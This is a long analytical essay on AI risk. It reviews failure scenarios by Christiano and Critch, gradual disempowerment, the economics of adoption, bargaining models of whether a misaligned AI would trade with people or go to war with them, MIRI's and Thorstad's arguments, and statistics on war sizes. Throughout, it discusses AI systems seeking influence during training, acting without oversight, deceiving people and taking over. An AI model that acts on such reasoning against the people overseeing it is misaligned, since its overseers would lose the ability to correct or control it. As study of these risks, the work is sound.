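### How small errors could add up

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how AI could cause a catastrophe without any single disastrous machine. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure over short periods. For example, a police force can use it to reduce reported crime, but actual crime prevention is harder to measure. At first, reported and actual crime mostly fall together. Later, the easiest way to improve the figures may be to suppress complaints or create a false sense of security. Similar problems arise when companies use profit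 as a proxy for value to customers, or when legislators use a law's apparent success as a proxy for its actual effects.

People would fix some of these problems by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. But Christiano expects the system to become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it. They would then automate the repairs too, and judge them by easily measured results. People might never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

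Christiano also describes a faster failure. Training searches through many possible behaviors, some of which involve seeking influence. An influence-seeking system could gain influence by performing well in training, so training would not necessarily remove it. He didn't know how often this would happen. He was somewhat reassured that training changes successful systems gradually, so early systems might get their goals roughly right before they were capable of scheming. But if a system's grasp of its goal was still imperfect, making it seek slightly more influence could raise its training score as easily as correcting its goal. On this account, a small error could grow during training.

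Such systems would mostly be useful until society depended on them so heavily that it could no longer recover if many failed together. At that point their incentives would change, and a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might set off the collapse. This implies a threshold that the formula leaves out. With b = 2, an increase in AI's share from 39% to 41% raises harm by about 11%, but if recovery becomes impossible at 40%, the same increase could turn bounded harm into existential catastrophe.

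The threshold would be hard to anticipate. Christiano points out that if people deal well with small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning. This makes a quick recovery such as OpenAI's in April 2025 less reassuring, though it is odd that the argument can make both good and bad outcomes with small failures seem worrying. His account is also a scenario, and he acknowledges that any precise story of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true in detail.

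### Is competition enough?

The AI systems Christiano describes fail because they pursue the wrong things. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, thinks humanity could lose control even if no single system or company were mainly to blame. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he discusses processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares them to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if the leader changes or one person wanders off.

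In his main story, companies buy software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that use less of it fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and eventually they can operate without anyone outside their network. They sell people many cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they have harmed anyone. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until people die out.

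Critch tells the story several ways. In one version software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of losing their customers. Every version ends the same way because competition still rewards whoever produces faster. Besides aligning individual systems, he therefore wants people to reduce competitive pressure and design better ways for companies and countries to cooperate.

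Christiano objected that the systems in this story are badly misaligned with their own shareholders. Competition can explain why firms produce and invest as much as possible, but an aligned firm would do the same and then use the proceeds as its owners wished. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading, and why, if food and oxygen were running out, aligned machines wouldn't work as hard to secure them as they did to build factories. He thought respecting human values would make a firm only slightly less efficient.

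Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls can compound. For example, 0.9999 is nearly 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. In his scenario, a company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even after the system warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none wants to stop alone.

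Small shortfalls can compound if no one corrects them. Suppose each round of decisions removes 1% of a company's remaining alignment with its owners. After 100 rounds, only 37% is left. But if the board restores it completely every ten rounds, it never falls below 90%. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the disagreement might be about how much work these corrections take. If a small team can make them in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned and competition causes much of the harm. If they take nearly as much work as the original training, the system was badly misaligned from the start.

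Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that competition would prevent people from stopping. A few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He thought their leaders would probably stop the race if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them that everyone, including them, was about to die. He believed reasonably good alignment between each system and its user would remove most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would cause extinction this century, compared with about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI power.

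Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument about mild misalignment in the strict sense. If a system's objective is close to what its owners want, it is hard to see why it would let them starve without warning them. Competition could still cause a disaster if, for example, advisers misjudged a military crisis or governments knowingly took huge risks, but those would be failures in addition to mild misalignment. This supports Barnett's view that slightly misaligned systems wouldn't cause extinction by default.

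However, Christiano also thought many customers would be reasonably happy with systems as misaligned as the ones in Critch's story, because the systems would do well on every check that people could understand. Companies would then have too little reason to correct them. If a system satisfied its board every quarter, a developer might call its misalignment mild even while the system steadily drifted away from what the board wanted. Soon after Critch's stories appeared, Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he called similar to them in many ways.

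### Losing influence while getting richer

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People can also influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy a product. If AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken. The argument doesn't require AI systems to seek power or suddenly become more capable.

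Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour in the United States has remained around 60% of GDP for more than a century, and that consumer spending is about 70%. People earn most of their spending money by working, so businesses have a strong reason to produce what workers want. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 400 units while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%. Wages rise from 60 to 80, so workers are better off, but their wages can buy a much smaller share of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Income from shares or a basic income could replace lost wages, but people might still have less say in economic decisions.

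They use "absolute disempowerment" for a worse outcome in which people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy might stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Even relative disempowerment could count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, because humanity would have lost most of its power to shape its future.

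The main reason to expect b to be high here is that each loss of influence makes it harder to prevent the next. A government that raises most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, while the companies have more money to influence the government. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to ones that don't. Workers can bring a country to a halt by striking when they do 90% of its work, but probably not when they do 10%. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough.

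Their argument doesn't show that slightly wrong objectives are particularly dangerous. If a society could lose control even with well-aligned systems, the loss would be partly a problem of institutions, and halving the harm from misalignment might hardly affect the risk of losing control. But systems that put slightly too much weight on profit or approval would add to the pressure from institutions that already reward those things.

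Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this account for treating technology as if it developed by itself and society only reacted. He points out that all the feedback in the account makes the danger worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that restrains a technology, because people notice what is happening to them, form movements and change laws. He finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition.

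This is a good objection to a smooth curve with a fixed exponent. Resistance could lower b or reverse the growth of AI's share. But Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and he uses historical comparisons mainly to suggest possibilities. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people will coordinate to stop the process, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to oppose this. Resistance is likely to be most effective while the economy still needs human labour, when the harm may not yet be obvious.

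Opposition to AI could also cause harm. Jedlička expects that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of powerful AI, whether or not it arrives. In that case, harm could rise sharply even when AI accounts for only a modest share of economic activity, and a model that counts only AI's errors would leave out that increase.

### Adopting a technology before knowing its harms

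Economists disagree about how fast to adopt a technology when nobody knows how harmful it will be. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that spreads through many sectors while society learns about its risks. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a technology that improves quickly can also do more damage if it turns out to be harmful.

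Firms don't adopt AI at the best rate, because they ignore some of the damage to others. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports the economists' tentative conclusion, which is to combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reaches a different conclusion by changing the assumption about learning. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) finds that faster adoption is generally better if people learn about harms only by using AI in the real world, because delay postpones both the benefits and the discovery of problems. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it.

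An example shows how both conclusions can be right. Suppose a technology brings 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, but has a 20% chance of also doing 30 units of damage a year. People can adopt it fully now, wait a year before deciding, or try it at a tenth of full scale for a year. The table gives the expected net benefit of each plan, assuming that a year is long enough to learn whether the technology does the damage and that people can always end a small trial.

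| How people learn, and whether they can withdraw | Adopt fully now | Wait a year | Try it at a tenth of full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn with time; full adoption is permanent | 40 | 72 | 72.4 |
| They learn only through use; they can withdraw | 76 | 68 | 72.4 |
| They learn only through use; full adoption is permanent | 40 | 36 | 72.4 |

In the first row, full adoption commits people to an average gain of 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 units a year, or 40 in all. Waiting gives up one year of benefits but lets them reject a harmful technology, so its expected value is 0.8 × 9 × 10 = 72. In the second row, people learn nothing by waiting. If they adopt now, they gain 100 units if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, they withdraw after a year and lose 20. The expected value of adopting now is therefore 76, and waiting would only delay finding out whether the technology is harmful.

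Delay is the better choice in the first row because learning comes with time and full adoption is permanent. If people could withdraw after a year, full adoption would be worth 76 there too. Which assumptions are realistic may depend on the harm. People discovered GPT-4o's flattery mainly through use, and OpenAI reversed it in days, which fits Gans's assumptions well. A gradual loss of human influence, by contrast, might become obvious only when people could no longer reverse it.

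A small trial does well in every row of the table. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar policy. A regulator chooses between immediate release and a controlled trial, and uses the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Taxes alone are not enough in their model because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one expects.

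But a small trial can mislead people when b is high. In the example, a tenth of full use brings 1 unit of benefit a year. If b = 1, a harmful technology does 3 units of damage in the trial, so people can see that it isn't worth having. If b = 2, it does only 0.3 units of damage and looks like a success. It would look worthwhile up to a third of full use, but at full use its damage would exceed its benefit by 20 units a year. Evaluators therefore need to test for damage that systems do together, and to check that people can still withdraw as use expands.

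### Where the economy is now

In the US Census Bureau's survey, 22% of US firms reported using AI in July 2026, up from about 18% in November 2025 on the same question. That is a relative increase of about 22% in eight months. If AI's share of activity rose in proportion and the unit cost stayed the same, harm would have risen by 22% if b = 1 and by 49% if b = 2. Continued growth at that rate would cancel a halving of the unit cost in about 28 months if b = 1, or 14 months if b = 2.

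However, the share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of AI's share of economic activity, because a firm that uses it to draft the occasional email counts as much as one that couldn't operate without it. The number of weekly ChatGPT users has the same weakness.

AI's share of activity could be much smaller than 22% and growing much faster. Suppose all firms are the same size and those using AI gave it 5% of their work in November and 7% in July. Its share of all work would then have risen from 0.9% to about 1.5%, or by 71%. With b = 2, that rise would more than cancel a halving of the unit cost within eight months.

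If the share is that low, most of the harm so far may have come from systems acting separately, even if interactions between them cause most of it later. A survey asking firms how long they could keep working without AI would be more useful for estimating b than another count of how many use it.

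## Would a powerful, slightly misaligned AI bargain with people or fight them?

If firms and governments could no longer manage without AI, people might be unable to correct a powerful system whose aims differed slightly from theirs. The harm would then depend on whether the system took what it wanted by force or kept working and trading under the same laws as everyone else.

In later writing, Barnett argued that compromise was more likely than conflict. He notes that an AI might do what people want either because it shares their values or because cooperation serves its own goals. For example, an AI that cares only about paper clips could take a job, do it well and spend its wages on paper clips. The AI and its employer would both gain, though they value completely different things.

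A takeover is risky because a system that tried and failed could lose everything. The system would also need allies, and any of them might expose the plan. With 50 allies who each have an independent 2% chance of exposing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A very capable system can get rich more safely by charging more for its work.

Barnett adds that AI systems would want secure property too. If today's systems seize people's savings, newer and more capable systems may later seize theirs. He compares people in this future with pensioners, who earn little but keep their savings, partly because workers expect to grow old themselves. People would start out owning a great deal of capital and could live on the income.

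He makes an exception for a single AI with more power than the rest of the world combined, including other AIs. He also thinks war between AIs and people is plausible, though not the default. The step about property is the weakest in his argument, because many societies have protected some groups' property but not others', and AI systems might likewise respect one another's property while taking people's. Setting that precedent would worry them only if they expected to be as weak as people one day.

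### A deal worth more than a fight

The rest of Barnett's argument closely follows the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In this model, two sides want the same resources, and each can accept a share or fight for the whole. Because fighting harms both sides, some division leaves both better off than a war would, as long as they agree about who would probably win and can trust each other to keep the deal.

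Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing 100 units, and fighting would cost the AI 5 units whether it won or lost. If it would win with probability 0.6, it can expect

0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55

units from fighting. People can expect 40, minus whatever the war costs them. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives people between 40 and 45 units.

If the AI would win with probability 0.99, it can expect 94 units from fighting and people can expect 1 at most. Both would still prefer some deals to fighting, but those deals leave people only 1 to 6 units. If people would lose more than 1 unit to the damage of a war, they would be better off getting nothing than fighting.

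As the AI's victory becomes certain, the most it would concede falls to 5 units, the amount it would lose by fighting. People's share then depends entirely on how much the AI would lose in defeating them. If it would lose only a tenth of a unit, it would concede no more than that.

A small share of the economy could still make people rich. If AI made the economy 100 times larger, 6% of it would be six times the size of today's economy. Barnett sees little reason to call that a catastrophe, though a longtermist might if the loss of the other 94% were permanent.

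### Promises that nobody can rely on

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the same model to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with people's, and can anticipate what others will do. Peace would be better for both sides, but he thinks they would be unusually likely to fail to reach it.

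One reason is that the balance of power would keep shifting. Suppose 100 units are at stake today and another 1,000 later. The AI has a 60% chance of winning a war today and a 99% chance later, a war today would settle who gets everything, and fighting costs each side 5% of whatever is at stake. By fighting today, people can expect

0.4 × 1,100 − 55 = 385

units. If they wait, they can get at most all 100 units today and 6% of the later 1,000, or 160 in total. They therefore do better to attack now.

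Both sides would prefer a permanent 60:40 split, which would give people 440 units instead of 385 and the AI 660 instead of 605. But the AI can't credibly promise to keep to it, because it will later be able to fight and get 940 of the 1,000 units rather than the agreed 600. If the AI expects people to attack for this reason, it may strike first.

Goldstein thinks AI's power could rise quickly because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help improve AI. He cites Fearon's later finding that rational opponents may still be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually. Sudden shifts are more dangerous. In 1981, for example, Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

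Some deals would change each side's bargaining power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who let an AI improve itself. Compromise on such deals is hard because even a limited right to self-improvement would give the AI some extra power to demand more.

The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of victory at 99% and people put it at 50%. With 100 units at stake and each side losing 5 by fighting, the AI won't accept less than 94 and people won't accept less than 45, so no deal is possible. Goldstein expects large disagreements because AI and humanity have never fought, and test scores are a poor guide to military strength. People may also be certain that they would win because they assume AI can only be a docile tool.

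If a war did begin, it might be hard to contain. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if a side believes the other is more than 50% likely to show it too. Human armies have often built this confidence around focal points, obvious stopping places such as a coastline, the line between soldiers and civilians, or the first use of nuclear weapons. An AI may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

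Goldstein doesn't estimate the chance of war. Some of his remedies would fit Barnett's view, such as giving AI systems property and contract rights so that both sides have more to gain from trade. Goldstein's argument is strongest on commitment. The AI systems Barnett describes can rely on courts to enforce their bargains, but courts can't guarantee the promises of a system that is about to become more powerful than they are.

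### When one side is sure to win

Goldstein leaves out AI systems that are far stronger than people, because they would need no more strategy against us than a person needs to step on an anthill. A participant in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* considered very unequal power while discussing whether two superintelligent AIs, only one of them aligned, could share the Earth. He argued that if both sides know who would win, the stronger one will choose to fight.

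That doesn't follow from certainty alone, because even an AI that is sure to win should concede a little to avoid the damage of a war. But the same participant argued that the damage could be tiny compared with what is at stake. A war on Earth can destroy only a minute part of the universe's resources, and an AI could protect itself by launching copies into space. If an AI wants whole galaxies, the 5% in the earlier example is far too high. That figure is more reasonable for an AI that wants only to run a profitable business, because a war could destroy everything it cares about.

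Another participant replied that the outcome would still be uncertain. He imagined an AI that could keep 60% of what it wanted by making peace. If it fought, it would have a 70% chance of losing nothing and a 30% chance of losing 99%. He concluded that it would choose peace, but his figures point the other way, since fighting is worth

0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 1% = 70.3%

on average. The AI would need an offer of more than 70.3% to prefer peace.

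Experiments with AI players of the board game Hex, cited elsewhere in the discussion, gave better support for uncertainty about who would win. A player needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two thirds of the games. This matches a simple model in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power and the highest number wins. In that model, a player with 1.5 times its opponent's computing power wins 60% of the time, and it needs 99 times as much to win 99% of the time. The result suggests that a modest lead need not guarantee victory in a war, though a war differs from a board game. Barnett expects many systems to improve side by side, which would make an AI much less likely to reach a 99% chance of winning than if it got far ahead of everyone else.

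### What a small difference in values changes

In all these examples, the AI is completely misaligned and places no value on the units that people hold. A mildly misaligned AI should value much of what people do with their resources. Let m be the fraction of a unit's value that the AI loses when people hold it instead. Complete misalignment means that m is 100%. If m is 5%, the AI values a unit held by people at 95% of a unit it holds itself.

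Let p be the AI's chance of winning and c the cost of fighting, as a fraction of the total. If people hold a share h, the AI's result is 1 − mh. If it fights, it can expect 1 − m(1 − p) − c. It therefore prefers peace as long as h is no more than

(1 − p) + c / m.

The table shows the largest share people could keep without giving an AI with a 99% chance of victory a reason to fight.

| Value the AI loses on people's share (m) | Fighting costs 5% | Fighting costs 1% | Fighting costs 0.1% |
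|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 11% | 3% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 51% | 11% | 2% |
| 5% | Everything | 21% | 3% |
| 1% | Everything | Everything | 11% |

If fighting would lose it 5%, an AI with an m of 5% would leave people everything they have, because it would lose more from the war than it would gain by winning. This strongly supports Barnett's view of slightly misaligned software. But people's safety depends on the AI's losses from fighting as well as the size of its error. If fighting would lose it only 0.1%, the same AI would fight unless people gave up 97% of the resources.

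A small m also makes the problems Goldstein raises less severe, if people value the AI's use of resources as highly as it values theirs. With an m of 10% and a fighting cost of 5%, the AI that put its chances of winning at 99% would let people keep up to 51%, and people who put their own chances at 50% would rather accept any share than fight. In the example with shifting power, people could expect 979 units from attacking today and up to 1,051 from waiting, so they would no longer have to attack. Losing control would also be less bad for them, because the AI would use the resources almost as they would.

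A system that cares about people would also count their deaths as a reason to avoid war, which makes peace even more attractive. However, m has to be small in the world the AI would create if it won. The work on proxy objectives showed that an objective can match human values almost everywhere in testing and still give its highest score to something terrible.

### Could a superintelligence be only slightly wrong?

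MIRI doubts that developers could build a superintelligence (an AI that substantially surpasses people in every ability) with goals that were only slightly wrong. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that human extinction is the default outcome if developers build one with anything like present methods. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares take the same view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The forum post *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* notes that almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the danger disagrees with a figure that high.

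MIRI argues that to complete long, difficult tasks, a system must keep pursuing its target when something gets in the way. People who try to switch the system off or change its goals are then obstacles too. More power and resources would help with almost any goal, so the system comes into conflict with people. The same could happen with a system that has good goals, but the conflict would be much less likely to hurt anyone.

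The argument therefore depends heavily on how wrong the goals are. MIRI expects training to produce goals that are only loosely related to what developers intended. It compares training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste helped their ancestors eat well but works badly now that people can make junk food. In the formula, MIRI expects m to be large and c close to zero, and on those assumptions people would keep almost nothing.

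An exchange in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* shows how much depends on these two quantities. One participant imagined an AI whose goal was to make a profit from a steel factory. She thought it would choose the safest method that used the fewest resources, and that killing everyone would use the most resources and also leave it with no customers. Someone replied that killing everyone would be easy and take few resources for a system much cleverer than people. He added that developers who could reliably give an AI the goal of running a profitable factory would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

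Christiano's answer in the same discussion was closer to MIRI's. He thought alignment methods usually fail when a system becomes able to overpower or outwit its overseers, and that training mostly constrains its behaviour only until then. He was therefore sceptical of recognisable near misses, in which an AI keeps most human values and gets a few wrong. But he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that misaligned systems would care enough about people to leave them a tiny slice of the universe, such as one part in 10³⁰. That would be roughly twice the mass of the Moon, if he meant a share of the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

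Shah gave rough figures for what would happen if alignment methods stopped working in more capable systems. He put 65% on no human values carrying over, 5% on some carrying over, and 30% on a lot carrying over but something still going wrong. The last group includes futures in which people survive and improve themselves but get only the Earth, because AI has taken everything else. He had barely thought about the question and expected his figures to change a great deal with more information. They still suggest that the chance of a near miss is not negligible, and that humanity could lose most of its future in one.

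### Does wanting power lead to taking over?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he doesn't think it follows that an AI would disempower humanity to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A slightly misaligned system, such as the one that overvalues green tea, might care about these things too.

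Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad examines a leading result, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In their model, an agent that shuts down stays in one state for ever, while an agent that keeps running can choose among many. Suppose it could end up in any of 99 other states, and each of the 100 states has a different value. If the values are assigned at random, shutdown has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best state, so in this sense staying on is better for most goals.

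Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also imagines developers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent could never leave. If Dreamland had 1,000 states, the same counting argument would imply that most agents prefer it to running freely, and developers would have an easy way to make AI safe. A sensible agent might instead regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents prefer, and the original argument that most agents would avoid shutdown loses its force too.

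His most important objection is that training doesn't give an agent random values. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her instead of helping her across. Thinking of more crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't give him random values either.

This is a good reply to the claim that almost any misaligned system would try to take over, but it doesn't establish how a particular system would behave. Thorstad's evidence on that is weaker. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But MIRI points out that an AI can answer an ethics test correctly without having the values it describes. Good answers in conversation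 also don't guarantee restraint during a difficult task. The agents in AISI's cybersecurity exercise deceived people although nobody had told them to.

Neither side has shown how large m would be in a very capable system. Thorstad's argument makes MIRI's 90% look far too confident, but it gives little reason to put the risk near zero.

### From a trillion dollars to everything

Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is useful because it separates very costly failures from the permanent loss of human control. It divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

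| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
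| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thus thought there was about a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, and that 60% of such failures would stop short of permanent disempowerment. The fifth step covers a wide range of harm, because a trillion dollars was only about 1% of world economic output in 2021, and people could recover from a failure a hundred times as costly.

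The 40% in that step applies only to systems that have already done great damage by seeking power. It would be far too high for an ordinary fault such as GPT-4o's flattery. Carlsmith's figures were rough personal judgements, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

More recent headline figures are harder to use for this purpose because none gives a separate probability for a disaster that does trillions of dollars of damage but leaves people in control. MIRI's figure of over 90% is for extinction alone. MIRI also quotes AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as suggesting a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, as putting the existential threat above 50%.

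That separation matters because Barnett's trade argument bears mainly on the fifth step. Suppose someone who otherwise accepted Carlsmith's 2021 figures found the argument convincing and lowered the probability of that step from 40% to 10%. The chance of existential catastrophe would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%, while the chance of a trillion-dollar failure would stay at 13.5%. Goldstein's argument would raise the fifth step's probability again, particularly if AI systems became much more powerful before anyone found a way to make their promises binding.

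## Does the comparison with war hold?

Barnett used war to explain why a lower estimate of harm might matter. He wrote that war is terrible and might even cause human extinction, perhaps through a severe nuclear winter, but that by default it doesn't. If he learned that wars do half as much harm as he had thought, he would probably become significantly less convinced that people need to act to prevent them. He added that the change might not be large, and that he wanted alignment researchers to estimate how large such a change would be for misalignment.

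His comparison with war is useful in practice because researchers can use centuries of records of war deaths to estimate how much of the expected harm comes from ordinary wars and how much from the worst ones.

### How large wars get

The Correlates of War dataset lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. About three quarters of them killed fewer than 26,625 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16,634,907.

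In the mid-20th century, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, meaning that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller exponent α makes huge wars more common. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the idea with modern methods in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and returned to it in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He estimated α at 1.53, give or take 0.07, for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and could not statistically distinguish these wars from random draws from the curve.

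With that exponent, a war that reaches a given death toll has about a 30% chance of reaching ten times that toll. Of the wars that kill at least 10,000 people, about 30% kill at least 100,000 and about 9% kill at least a million.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a longer and much rougher record of 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The record counts civilian casualties and includes some mass killings by dictatorships. Their results for conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties correspond to an α of about 1.67.

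A power law with an exponent of 2 or less has an infinite average, but wars can't kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore capped deaths at the world's population, then 7.2 billion. After scaling past conflicts up to match today's population, they estimated that the true average size of a large conflict was about twice the historical average. The historical average is probably too low because the worst wars are so rare that even two thousand years may contain too few of them.

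### If ordinary wars cost half as much

Suppose that war sizes follow Clauset's curve all the way from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion. Wars of size x contribute x × x^(−1.53), or x^(−0.53), to the expected number of deaths. Adding up these contributions between any two sizes a and b gives an amount proportional to b^0.47 − a^0.47. Wars with more than 10 million deaths therefore account for

(8,000,000,000^0.47 − 10,000,000^0.47) / (8,000,000,000^0.47 − 1,000^0.47) ≈ 96%

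of all expected deaths, although fewer than one war in 100 is that large. If every smaller war did half as much harm, the total would fall by only about 2%.

On these figures, typical wars account for very little of the total harm from war, so Barnett would have almost no reason to care less about preventing war if he learned that they were half as bad. This may seem wrong because people tend to picture a typical war.

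However, the 96% comes mostly from wars larger than any that have happened. The upper limit of 8 billion deaths is about 480 times the number of battle deaths in the Second World War, and a lower limit would change the result a great deal.

| Largest possible war | Share of expected deaths from wars above 10 million | Fall in the total if smaller wars do half as much harm |
|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million deaths | 21% | 39% |
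| 100 million | 66% | 17% |
| 1 billion | 89% | 6% |
| 8 billion | 96% | 2% |

If no war could be worse than the Second World War, Barnett's discovery would remove more than a third of the expected deaths, which would be a good reason to reconsider priorities. The exponent matters less than the limit on a war's size. With the limit at 8 billion deaths, an exponent of 1.46 gives a share of 97%, 1.60 gives 93%, and Cirillo and Taleb's 1.67 gives 90%.

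Cirillo and Taleb argue for taking a very high limit on war deaths seriously. A war in ancient Italy could not have affected people in Australia, but with modern weapons and connections between countries, a war could now reach everyone. However, no conflict in their data killed more than 19% of the world's population, and other curves can fit the known wars about as well but fall much faster for larger ones. A war that killed everyone would also probably do so largely through hunger, cold or disease, and a curve fitted to battle deaths is a poor guide to deaths from those causes.

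Taken literally, Clauset's curve implies slightly less than a 2% chance per century of a war large enough to kill everyone now alive. That agrees with Barnett's view that war doesn't cause extinction by default, but the number depends entirely on extending the curve far beyond the data.

### Have large wars become rarer?

Large wars have been less frequent since the Second World War, and researchers disagree about whether this "long peace" reflects a real change. Clauset counts a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

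Clauset tested whether chance could explain this by simulating many histories in which the underlying risk never changed. He kept the years in which real wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars, and 11% contained a burst of violence like that of 1914–1939. He concluded that the long peace could easily be luck, though he couldn't rule out a modest change. He told Nautilus that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the sizes and dates of wars alone could show that something had changed.

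Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend. In their data, conflicts with at least 5 million casualties were 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one is weak evidence of progress.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat objected that researchers can't conclude nothing changed without directly comparing the periods before and after the Second World War. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) searched for changes without choosing dates in advance and found them around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) developed another test that uses the full range of battle deaths instead of only the largest wars.

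Part of the disagreement is about how to measure war deaths. Pinker prefers to measure them as a share of the world's population, because this approximates the risk to an individual. Clauset replies that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars haven't changed.

This dispute matters less for Barnett's comparison than one might expect. If all wars became half as frequent, expected deaths would halve, but wars that kill more than 10 million people would still account for 96% of them. If only those very large wars became half as frequent, their share would fall to 92%. Either way, learning that smaller wars did less harm would barely change the total, as long as a war really could kill close to 8 billion people.

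### Small wars that become large ones

So far the calculation has treated small and large wars as separate, but many large wars start small. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied how the number of battle deaths changed from year to year in wars between 1946 and 2008. They found that large wars became large because the fighting escalated. These wars were not unusually long and did not typically begin with intense fighting. In each further year of a war, there was about a 10% chance that annual deaths would roughly double and a 1% chance that they would rise at least tenfold.

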